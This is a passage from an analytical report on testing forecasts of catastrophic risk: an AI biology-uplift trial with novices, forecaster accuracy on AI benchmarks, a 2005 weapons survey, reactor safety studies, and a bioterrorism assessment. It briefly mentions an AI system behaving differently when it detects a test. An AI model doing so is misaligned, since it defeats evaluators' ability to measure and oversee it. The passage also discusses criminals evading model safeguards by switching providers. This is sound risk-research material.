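Experts have forecast smaller steps towards a catastrophe, such as how well novices do in a laboratory or how quickly AI systems improve on a test. Researchers can now compare some of those forecasts with what happened, which nobody can do for a forecast of human extinction.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological risk, the most direct test comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind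 and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, which ended in producing a harmless virus.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on keeping human cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

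The trial may also understate what AI can do for a determined user. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors, notes that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with participants' skill at using it, and that many people may be slow to learn.

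### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their panel of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the success rate in each group:

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

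The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts lay between those of the other two groups. The panel's forecast for the internet group was not clearly wrong, because a true success rate of 12% would still produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about one time in eleven. The forecast for the AI group was much further off. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about one in 280.

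The evidence that superforecasters predict laboratory results better than virologists is weak. Parry and colleagues compared each group with the others, and none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). When they randomly redrew their sample many times, the order of the three groups held in just over three-quarters of the draws. They regard this as robust, but it leaves a sizeable chance that another panel would have produced a different order.

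The ranking also depends on what a modeller needs. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but their medians implied that AI would double the rate. The virologists' medians implied that AI would multiply it by about 1.33, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.4. For a model that multiplies a known baseline by AI's effect, the virologists' ratio would have been the better input, even though both of the success rates they forecast were far too high.

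The trial's planners did worse than the panel. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, and they designed the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Mistaken expert judgement about the baseline therefore weakened an experiment meant to replace such judgement. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, so the problem may not be limited to biology.

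Growing cells was expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved harder than expected. An expert who had only a general view about whether novices can learn laboratory work would have been wrong about either growing cells or the other two tasks.

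### Why the outbreak estimate barely moved

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest kept theirs. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small for a panel of this size. A footnote appears to put the first median at 0.2% with the 12 people who later dropped out included, but the main text gives 0.3% for the full panel.

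A fall of one-third could be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster attributed 40% of the 0.3% risk to novices using AI. If those novices succeed about a fifth as often as expected, that part of the risk shrinks from 0.12% to about 0.02%, and the total falls to 0.2%.

But the panel's other answers imply a larger revision. Its median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% for a repeat of the trial in which a quarter of the AI group succeeded, so a forecaster who expected a 27% success rate in 2025 should have started near 0.7%, not at the panel's 0.3%. The medians cannot show that any one forecaster was inconsistent, but they suggest that many had not calculated the outbreak risk from the success rate they expected. If so, correcting the success rate would have little effect on their risk estimates.

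The forecasters' outbreak estimates moved closer together. They saw the trial results and each other's answers at the same time, so the change could reflect either learning from the trial or conformity.

For the laboratory question, learning is a good explanation. The median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat was 7%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. People who have just seen a measured rate of 5.2% have good reason to predict a similar rate, though they may also be anchoring on a result from models that have since been superseded.

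The trial did not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic or how far a disease would spread. If only its result had changed people's minds, those who had expected AI to help a lot would have lowered their outbreak estimates, and those who had expected little help would have had no reason to change theirs. So if the nine people who raised their estimates had started well below the median, conformity would be the more likely explanation. Dropouts could also have narrowed the range without anyone changing their mind, if people with unusual views were more likely to leave. Organisers could separate learning from conformity by showing everyone the trial result and showing the other forecasts to a randomly chosen half.

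### AI improved faster than forecasters expected

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's performance in tests. The clearest case is the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants in the 2025 biosecurity survey had not expected AI to match the best virologists on it until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute believes that AI had probably also reached a second level in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

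The experts' forecasts were off by more than five years, and this became clear within months, so many of them must have underestimated what AI could already do as well as how fast it would improve. Organisers could have reduced that underestimate of current AI by showing them recent test results. The error matters for the panel's estimate that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI reached the level they were asked about, because most of them had treated reaching it as a distant possibility.

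The novices in Active Site's trial had access to the same model, o3. According to METR, it had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Even a modeller who had forecast that test score perfectly would not have known how many novices would succeed in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer.

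*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed forecasts of general AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that here too, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the actual score fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament repeated the test with different people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

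| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes surprised both experts and superforecasters, but the experts had given them a higher average probability (24.6%, against 9.7%). How much more a modeller should trust the experts depends on whether the outcomes are independent. If they were, multiplying each group's probabilities would make the full set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models probably contributed to all four. If they count as a single test, the ratio is closer to 2.5, which is the ratio of the two averages.

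Forecasters still seem to struggle to predict how fast AI is improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but most of the predicted increase had happened in under three weeks, with more than seven months of the year left.

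### Accuracy and long-run risk in the 2022 tournament

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores the 169 participants on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon dioxide capture.

The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters were closer on both questions. A modeller therefore cannot correct technology forecasts by shifting them all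 in one direction, or assume that specialists beat generalists in every field.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

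The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. They would be little use for forecasting a catastrophe. A no-change rule would predict each year that extinction will not happen, and would be wrong only in the year it did.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

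This result is stronger evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. Even with all 169 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions also partly reflect luck, which makes a real correlation look smaller. But performance weights based on these data would not help a modeller settle the dispute about extinction, because they would favour neither side.

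More questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcome will provide some evidence of how accurate their views of AI progress were, but much less about their views of the danger.

### The 2005 survey on weapons of mass destruction

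Long-range forecasts of attacks have a much older test. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) gives the answers of the 85 who replied:

| Attack anywhere in the world | Five years: median (mean) | Ten years: median (mean) |
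|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological attack on a major part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of these attacks had happened by the time they wrote. The chemical question covered only attacks by terrorists, so the Syrian government's sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 did not count. People could also have disputed whether a smaller attack counted, because of words such as "major" and "numerous fatalities".

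The lack of attacks is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems. If the four risks were independent, the chance of a decade with no attack of any kind was 33% using the experts' median answers and 20% using the means. If the same yearly risks had continued until 2024, the chance of no attack would be about 12% with the medians and 5% with the means. That is stronger evidence against the experts, though they made no forecasts of attacks beyond ten years. An event with a 10% chance usually does not happen, so the five-year estimates could have been valid without the gruesome 2010 that the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested they required.

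Four people were wrongly certain that there would be a nuclear attack within ten years, and three were wrongly certain of a chemical one. Lugar had promised not to attribute answers to individuals, so nobody could use these errors to track who forecast well.

The experts' forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons give a clearer test. The median answers were two new countries within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, was the only addition over the whole period, and some respondents may already have counted it as a nuclear power. Of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question, 69 predicted at least two new countries, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question. If countries acquired the weapons independently, at the average rate the experts expected over twenty years, the chance of one or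 no additions would have been about one in 200. One country's decision can influence another's, so the evidence against the forecasts is weaker than that figure suggests, but they were still far too high. The five- and ten-year questions were also among those on which the experts agreed most, and Lugar called the answers "extremely consistent".

Two explanations fit the outcomes. One is that experts tend to exaggerate the dangers they specialize in. In an appendix on how others used the survey, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote a 2005 Wall Street Journal article by Carl Bialik, who argued that a greater risk makes the experts' knowledge more valuable and that politicians commission such surveys to raise alarm. The other is that warnings led governments to do more to prevent attacks and the spread of weapons, in which case the forecasts may have been reasonable when the experts made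 them.

The survey's best-known numbers come from Lugar, who wrote that the combined risk of an attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. The questionnaire had no question about combined risk, so these were not the experts' forecasts. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce either figure from the averages or medians. Combining the medians as if the four risks were independent comes close, at 48% and 67%, but Lugar rejected that calculation because the risks are linked.

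He also warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most later works citing it left out the warning. One news headline put the chance of a nuclear terrorist act in the next decade at 70%, although that figure covered four kinds of weapon. Booker and colleagues also estimated that the type of attack and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between respondents, so a different 85 experts might have produced quite different numbers.

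### What an error in one step says about the total

A risk model's total can look right even when its factors are wrong, because errors can cancel. In late 2024, an expert might have given AI a 20% chance of matching the best virologists by the following summer, expected 27% of novices to succeed with such an AI system, and ignored every other way of succeeding. Multiplying the two gives an expected success rate of 5.4%, almost the same as the 5.2% in the trial. The expert would have been wrong about both the speed of AI progress and how much AI helps novices, and would probably be wrong again if they used the same beliefs to predict the effect of a better AI system.

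Correcting one factor may also leave most of the uncertainty in place. Suppose a model has four independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction. Learning one of the four exactly would reduce this to a factor of about 54. The laboratory trial roughly measured one factor for one generation of AI models. A large change in the final probability would therefore have been surprising unless the forecasters had based most of it on that factor.

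The same reasoning applies to the low forecasts of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster accepts the LEAP panel's medians for deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and raises their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 30% because of the benchmark results. Their overall estimate of the risk roughly doubles, from 0.17% to 0.36%. But a forecaster who expects even very capable AI to stay under control can accept every benchmark result and still estimate a very low risk. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed about AI's likely capabilities by 2100, so better forecasts of capability would not have brought them much closer.

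METR found advance predictions a useful reference point for judging a study's result. Modellers can also find out in advance which results matter by asking for conditional forecasts, as Parry and colleagues did for repeats of the laboratory trial. If a forecaster would give the same probability of an outbreak after any outcome, the trial cannot test that probability. This is worth knowing before paying for a trial, since Active Site's cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new leading AI models came out while it was running.

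## What reactor safety and official bioterrorism assessments show

Nuclear engineers have had half a century to compare their estimates of rare disasters with actual events, since the US government published its first full estimate of reactor risk in 1975. Reviewers have since criticised that estimate in detail, a second official study has redone it with formal expert panels, and several reactors have melted down. In the 2000s US officials built a similar model for bioterrorism. Critics objected that attackers respond to defences, a problem that hardly arises for pumps and valves.

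### The Reactor Safety Study

A 1957 government study estimated how much damage a large reactor accident could do, but treated the probability of one as impossible to estimate. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1972 to try to estimate that probability. His team's work became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

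The main danger was a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. None had happened in a commercial reactor of the kind the team studied, so the team divided the accident into parts. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows each combination of safety systems that work or fail. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a pump that does not run, and works backwards through everything that could cause it. The team gave each part a probability and combined the probabilities. It took many of them from the records of reactors and other industries, and used engineers' judgement where the records were missing or sparse.

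The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team claimed this estimate was accurate to within a factor of 5, which gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. They had examined only two reactors in detail but extended the results to 98 others.

### What the Lewis review criticised

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group that included earlier critics and defenders of Rasmussen's study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted the use of judgement, pointing out that betting odds at a racecourse are also opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over time. Rasmussen's engineers had judged individual steps of a kind they knew, rather than guessing the probability of a core melt as a whole. The reviewers worried most about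 steps that nobody had experience of, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel.

Their sharpest criticism concerned failures with a shared cause. Some reactors shut down by inserting control rods into the core, and the team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. The probability for a single rod, based on records, was one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the probability for three is one in a trillion. If one rod failure in every hundred has a cause that stops all the rods, the probability is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. An ordinary mean would have given one in two million, 500 times as high.

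Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The one-in-a-trillion figure left out the shared causes of failure that the team was trying to estimate, yet using it lowered the answer a thousandfold. Experience also suggested that the study underestimated the chance that shutdown would fail. A test in Germany had found the whole shutdown system out of action in a reactor of US design. From that one failure, the Commission's staff calculated a failure probability four to five times the study's figure.

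The study also treated events with a definite cause as random. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems at once, and the last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they had used up the air in a tank they shared. The study assumed that such valves fail at random after an average of five and a half hours, and so calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. The reviewers noted that, by the same formula, a car that has just travelled 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

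The choice of experts also affected the results. A panel of medical specialists had advised on deaths from radiation. Lewis and colleagues found its figure for the lethal dose reasonable, but other respectable figures would have halved or doubled the estimated early deaths. For cancers after low doses, they thought scholarly estimates went as high as five to ten times the study's values. The study team understated the uncertainty because it had not covered the full range of opinion in the field.

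The reviewers could not say whether the study's overall estimate was too high or too low. Some errors exaggerated the danger, because the team had found no way to allow for operators improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry. But the reviewers were certain that the factor of 5 was too small. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work by the US electricity industry's research institute, disagreed. It concluded that the study probably overstated the risk, and that if it understated it, it did so by a factor of less than 4.

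The study defended its method with 50 cases in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of 4. Lewis and colleagues replied that these were simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component. Accurate predictions for such devices are weak evidence that a model has captured the ways a whole plant can fail.

### What the study got right

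The review group had much more confidence in the study's account of which accidents mattered. In one of the two reactors, the team had traced the largest share of the core-melt risk to a check valve problem, which the operators of the reactors concerned had dealt with by 1978. The team had also identified small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important sources of risk. The reviewers complained that the Commission's research and inspection programmes hardly reflected these findings.

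In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the Commission as saying that it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

About ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. This was a small leak made worse by human error, a class of accident that the study had singled out. Inspectors who had used the study to decide what to check would have focused on this kind of accident.

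The study's estimate of overall frequency is harder to judge. Lewis and colleagues mention 659 reactor-years of worldwide experience with reactors of this general type. At the study's central estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was only about 3%. At the top of the study's range, it was about 15%. One early accident is therefore evidence, though not proof, that the central estimate was too low.

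By the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implies 0.7 core melts in that time. There were three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per about 4,800 reactor-years. That rate is four times the central estimate and just inside the stated range. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five melts, or one per 2,900 reactor-years, which is seven times the central estimate and outside the range. Both counts leave out smaller accidents in which part of the fuel melted.

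The comparison also favors the critics in one respect, because the study covered only US plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. US plants have had one major core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years, and the study's central estimate implies about a one in five chance of at least one over that period. Operators also made many changes after Three Mile Island, so the later record does not reflect the plants as they were in 1975. Even with thousands of reactor-years of operation, we can't tell precisely how far off the estimate was.

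Fukushima shows the problem with shared causes most clearly. An earthquake cut off outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. If each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of melting down in a year and the three were independent, the chance of all three melting down in the same year would be one in 8 trillion. The 1975 study had concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk, partly by using the square-root method that had produced the one-in-a-billion figure for control rods. Lewis and colleagues had objected that an earthquake stresses the whole plant at once.

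### Formal panels in NUREG-1150

The Commission later sponsored a new study, NUREG-1150, of five plants, including the two from 1975. Critics faulted an early draft for using expert judgement informally, so the team set up formal panels. Specialists from laboratories, universities and industry received training in probability, studied the evidence and discussed it. They then gave their estimates separately, and the team averaged them with equal weights.

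The panels mostly considered questions that experiments had not settled, such as how a containment building would behave after the fuel had melted. Each question concerned a physical process in a particular structure, and the experts could run calculations before they answered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a further draft in April 1989 and ordered another peer review because it planned to use the results in its policy on severe accidents.

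A formal procedure did not guarantee agreement. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each ran an expert study of earthquake hazards at plants in the eastern United States. Livermore's average estimates were much higher at many sites, and one ground-motion expert accounted for much of the difference. A committee chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, later concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical. This is encouraging because organisers can correct a procedure, but they found the problem only because two groups had studied the same sites.

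### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

A presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security to regularly assess the threat from biological weapons. According to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, the department completed its first assessment in January 2006 and published the report that October. The assessment covered 28 biological agents.

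The assessment used an event tree, as the reactor studies had. Some branches stood for physical events and others for decisions by terrorists, such as which agent to use. Intelligence analysts gave probability distributions for these decisions. The model combined these distributions with estimates of deaths, illness and economic damage to calculate each agent's share of the total risk.

The department asked the Council to review the method. An interim report in 2007 called it adequate but incomplete. The final review, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results, models more detailed than the data could support, and a basic problem in how the assessment treated terrorist behaviour. A draft recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected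 its deficiencies.

### Why an attacker's choice is not a fixed parameter

Strengthening a reactor's pump does not make the valve beside it more likely to fail, but a terrorist group that sees a government stockpile a vaccine may choose a different disease. The Council's draft therefore argued that the probability of a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Analysts give a group a 70% chance of using method A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 30% chance of using method B, which would kill 800. The expected toll of an attack is 940 deaths. A new defence halves the toll of method A. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 590, so the defence appears to save 350 lives. But if the group notices the defence and always uses method B, the toll is 800 and the defence saves only 140 lives.

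A model with fixed probabilities can also underestimate how many lives a defence saves, if the defence persuades the group to give up. In either case, the model misjudges the value of defences, which is what a government most needs to learn from it. Rankings were the most trustworthy output of reactor assessments because a plant's parts do not change in response to an inspection. Rankings of defences against terrorists are less trustworthy because terrorists can change their plans in response to the defences.

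The Council proposed models in which the attacker makes a decision. In one, a decision tree, the group compares its options and picks the one that best serves its aims. In another, the defender moves first and the attacker responds. If L(a, d) is the expected loss from attack a when the government has chosen defence d, the government looks for

the d that minimises the largest L(a, d) over all attacks a

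In the example, the largest loss is 1,000 before the new defence and 800 after it. Halving the toll of method A a second time would save no more lives, because method B is now the worst attack. In a model with fixed probabilities, the second halving would appear to save another 175 lives.

### The department's reply

The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) replied that the proposed models assume too much about terrorists. To choose the worst attack, a group must know which attack is worst, and even the US government could not always predict that after years of modelling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, which nobody had. The department also argued that terrorists' objectives are too complex to reduce to maximising damage.

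This is a strong objection to treating the worst case as a forecast. In the example, if the group has only a 50% chance of noticing the defence and changing its plans, the expected toll is 695, halfway between 590 and 800. The Council's approach still needs experts to estimate that 50%, although they now judge what attackers want and know instead of which attack they will choose.

The department also said that its analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they estimated the probabilities. It said a member of the Council's committee had agreed that this was possible. That answers the objection for the defences in place at the time, but it does not help a government compare new defences, because each one could change the attackers' choice. Analysts could give a separate set of probabilities for each combination of defences, but the number of sets would double with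 every defence added.

The Council's draft recommended replacing the probability distributions with single probabilities, because this would leave the expected results unchanged. The department answered that the distributions showed officials how uncertain the ranking of agents was. Both are right if the steps are independent. The average of a product then equals the product of the averages, so the expected results stay the same, but only the distributions show the spread.

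The Council also objected to reporting each agent's risk only as a share of the total. The department replied that White House officials had wanted relative risks. It admitted one error, in an equation for repeated attacks, and said the error changed the absolute risk by a factor of two but did not affect the shares. The shares would also stay the same if every agent's risk were ten times higher, so a government can use them to help divide a budget among agents but not to decide how large the budget should be.

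The department also claimed that the Council had criticised the wrong disease model, one proposed for 2008 instead of the one used in 2006. Outsiders can't easily settle this because the assessment is classified. The department pointed out that the scientists who checked the Council's review before publication could not read the assessment either.

For its 2008 assessment, the Department of Homeland Security corrected the equation, changed how it calculated relative risk, and added indirect economic, environmental and agricultural losses. It deferred new models of attackers' decisions to research planned for the 2009 financial year. The department publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

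### Which of the reactor conditions hold for AI

SaferAI cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for AI risk models, but reactor engineers had drawings of the plant, knew what each valve did and could list most of the ways it might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that frontier AI cannot be known in this way, because the systems are general-purpose, work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. Touzet and colleagues add that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, which comes from training instead of design. An expert who estimates the chance of losing control of such a system is judging something close to the whole accident, which Rasmussen's engineers avoided doing.

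Models of misuse are closer to the reactor case, because investigators know the broad stages of a ransomware attack from past crimes. They also have partial data, as reactor analysts did for pumps and valves. But a pump's failure rate changes slowly, so last year's record is still useful, whereas data on what attackers can do with AI go out of date much faster. For loss of control, the data come mainly from contained tests.

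Repeated review is the condition that AI developers and governments could most easily meet. Reviewers returned to the same reactor designs for fifteen years, and the Lewis review alone took about a year. Many AI models would be replaced before a year-long review ended, but the review could still improve a risk model's structure and the way its developers question experts. Reviewers would also need access to the evidence. Lewis and colleagues found the 1975 study so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it properly, and secrecy made the bioterrorism assessment similarly hard to check. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure for AI.

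Nuclear regulators also never relied on estimated probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine such estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They doubt that developers can offer such guarantees while AI systems remain so opaque. If they are right, decisions about AI would have to depend more on risk models than decisions about reactors do, even though the inputs to the AI models are weaker.

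The objection from adaptive attackers applies fully to AI misuse. If one company blocks criminals from using its model, they may switch to another company's or go back to older methods. Suppose a safeguard blocks 60 of 100 attacks, and half of the blocked attackers find a substitute that works equally well. The safeguard then prevents 30 attacks, but a risk model that assumes attackers do not adapt would count 60. Modellers can allow for this by asking experts what a blocked attacker would do next and including the answer as a separate parameter. Loss of control may raise a similar problem, because an AI system that behaves differently when it detects a test has no single failure rate to measure.

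## Do these models add rigour or only an appearance of precision

People who build AI risk models admit that many of the inputs are weak. Some critics argue that a weak number is worse than none, because officials will treat it as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case about estimates of human extinction risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting as research and think it may help companies, but they don't think governments should base policy on the probabilities it produces.

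### Past cases, theories and track records

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data used, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested counting extinct animal species, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it.

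A forecaster can also use a tested theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters of AI risk have no equivalent theory. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

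The numbers depend on the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the chart.

The objection that these models add only an appearance of precision is strong against a single number for extinction. It is weaker against a model with many parameters, because experts can base some of their estimates on past cases, such as previous ransomware attacks, though they have no past cases for the loss-of-control parameters.

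Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can use forecasters' records on other questions to detect whether they exaggerate rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer risk. A 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster score higher would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under a logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

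That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect, and about 300 independent events would expose someone who gives 1% to events that almost never happen. Researchers can therefore detect exaggerated small risks in fields with hundreds of rare events to ask about. AI catastrophe doesn't offer that many, so the argument still applies to the forecasts it was meant for.

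### Who has to justify the number

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. If a government stops companies from openly releasing their AI models, it must explain to the people who lose out why the sacrifice is necessary. It cannot do that by citing a probability that nobody can explain, even if an expert sincerely believes it.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also take a view of the risk when they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They answered partly that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the estimates being unreliable. Someone who places the burden on whoever creates a danger would reach the opposite conclusion from the same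 evidence.

Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which the total risk does not show. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be almost zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Astronomers can at least estimate the risk if nobody acts, but it is unclear what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

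This is a good objection to headline probabilities of doom, and a reason to prefer models that compare the risk with and without a particular measure. The 2025 biosecurity survey made this comparison for two sets of safeguards. Its estimates were still judgements, but about a choice that a government could make.

### Elicitation as a cheap substitute for research

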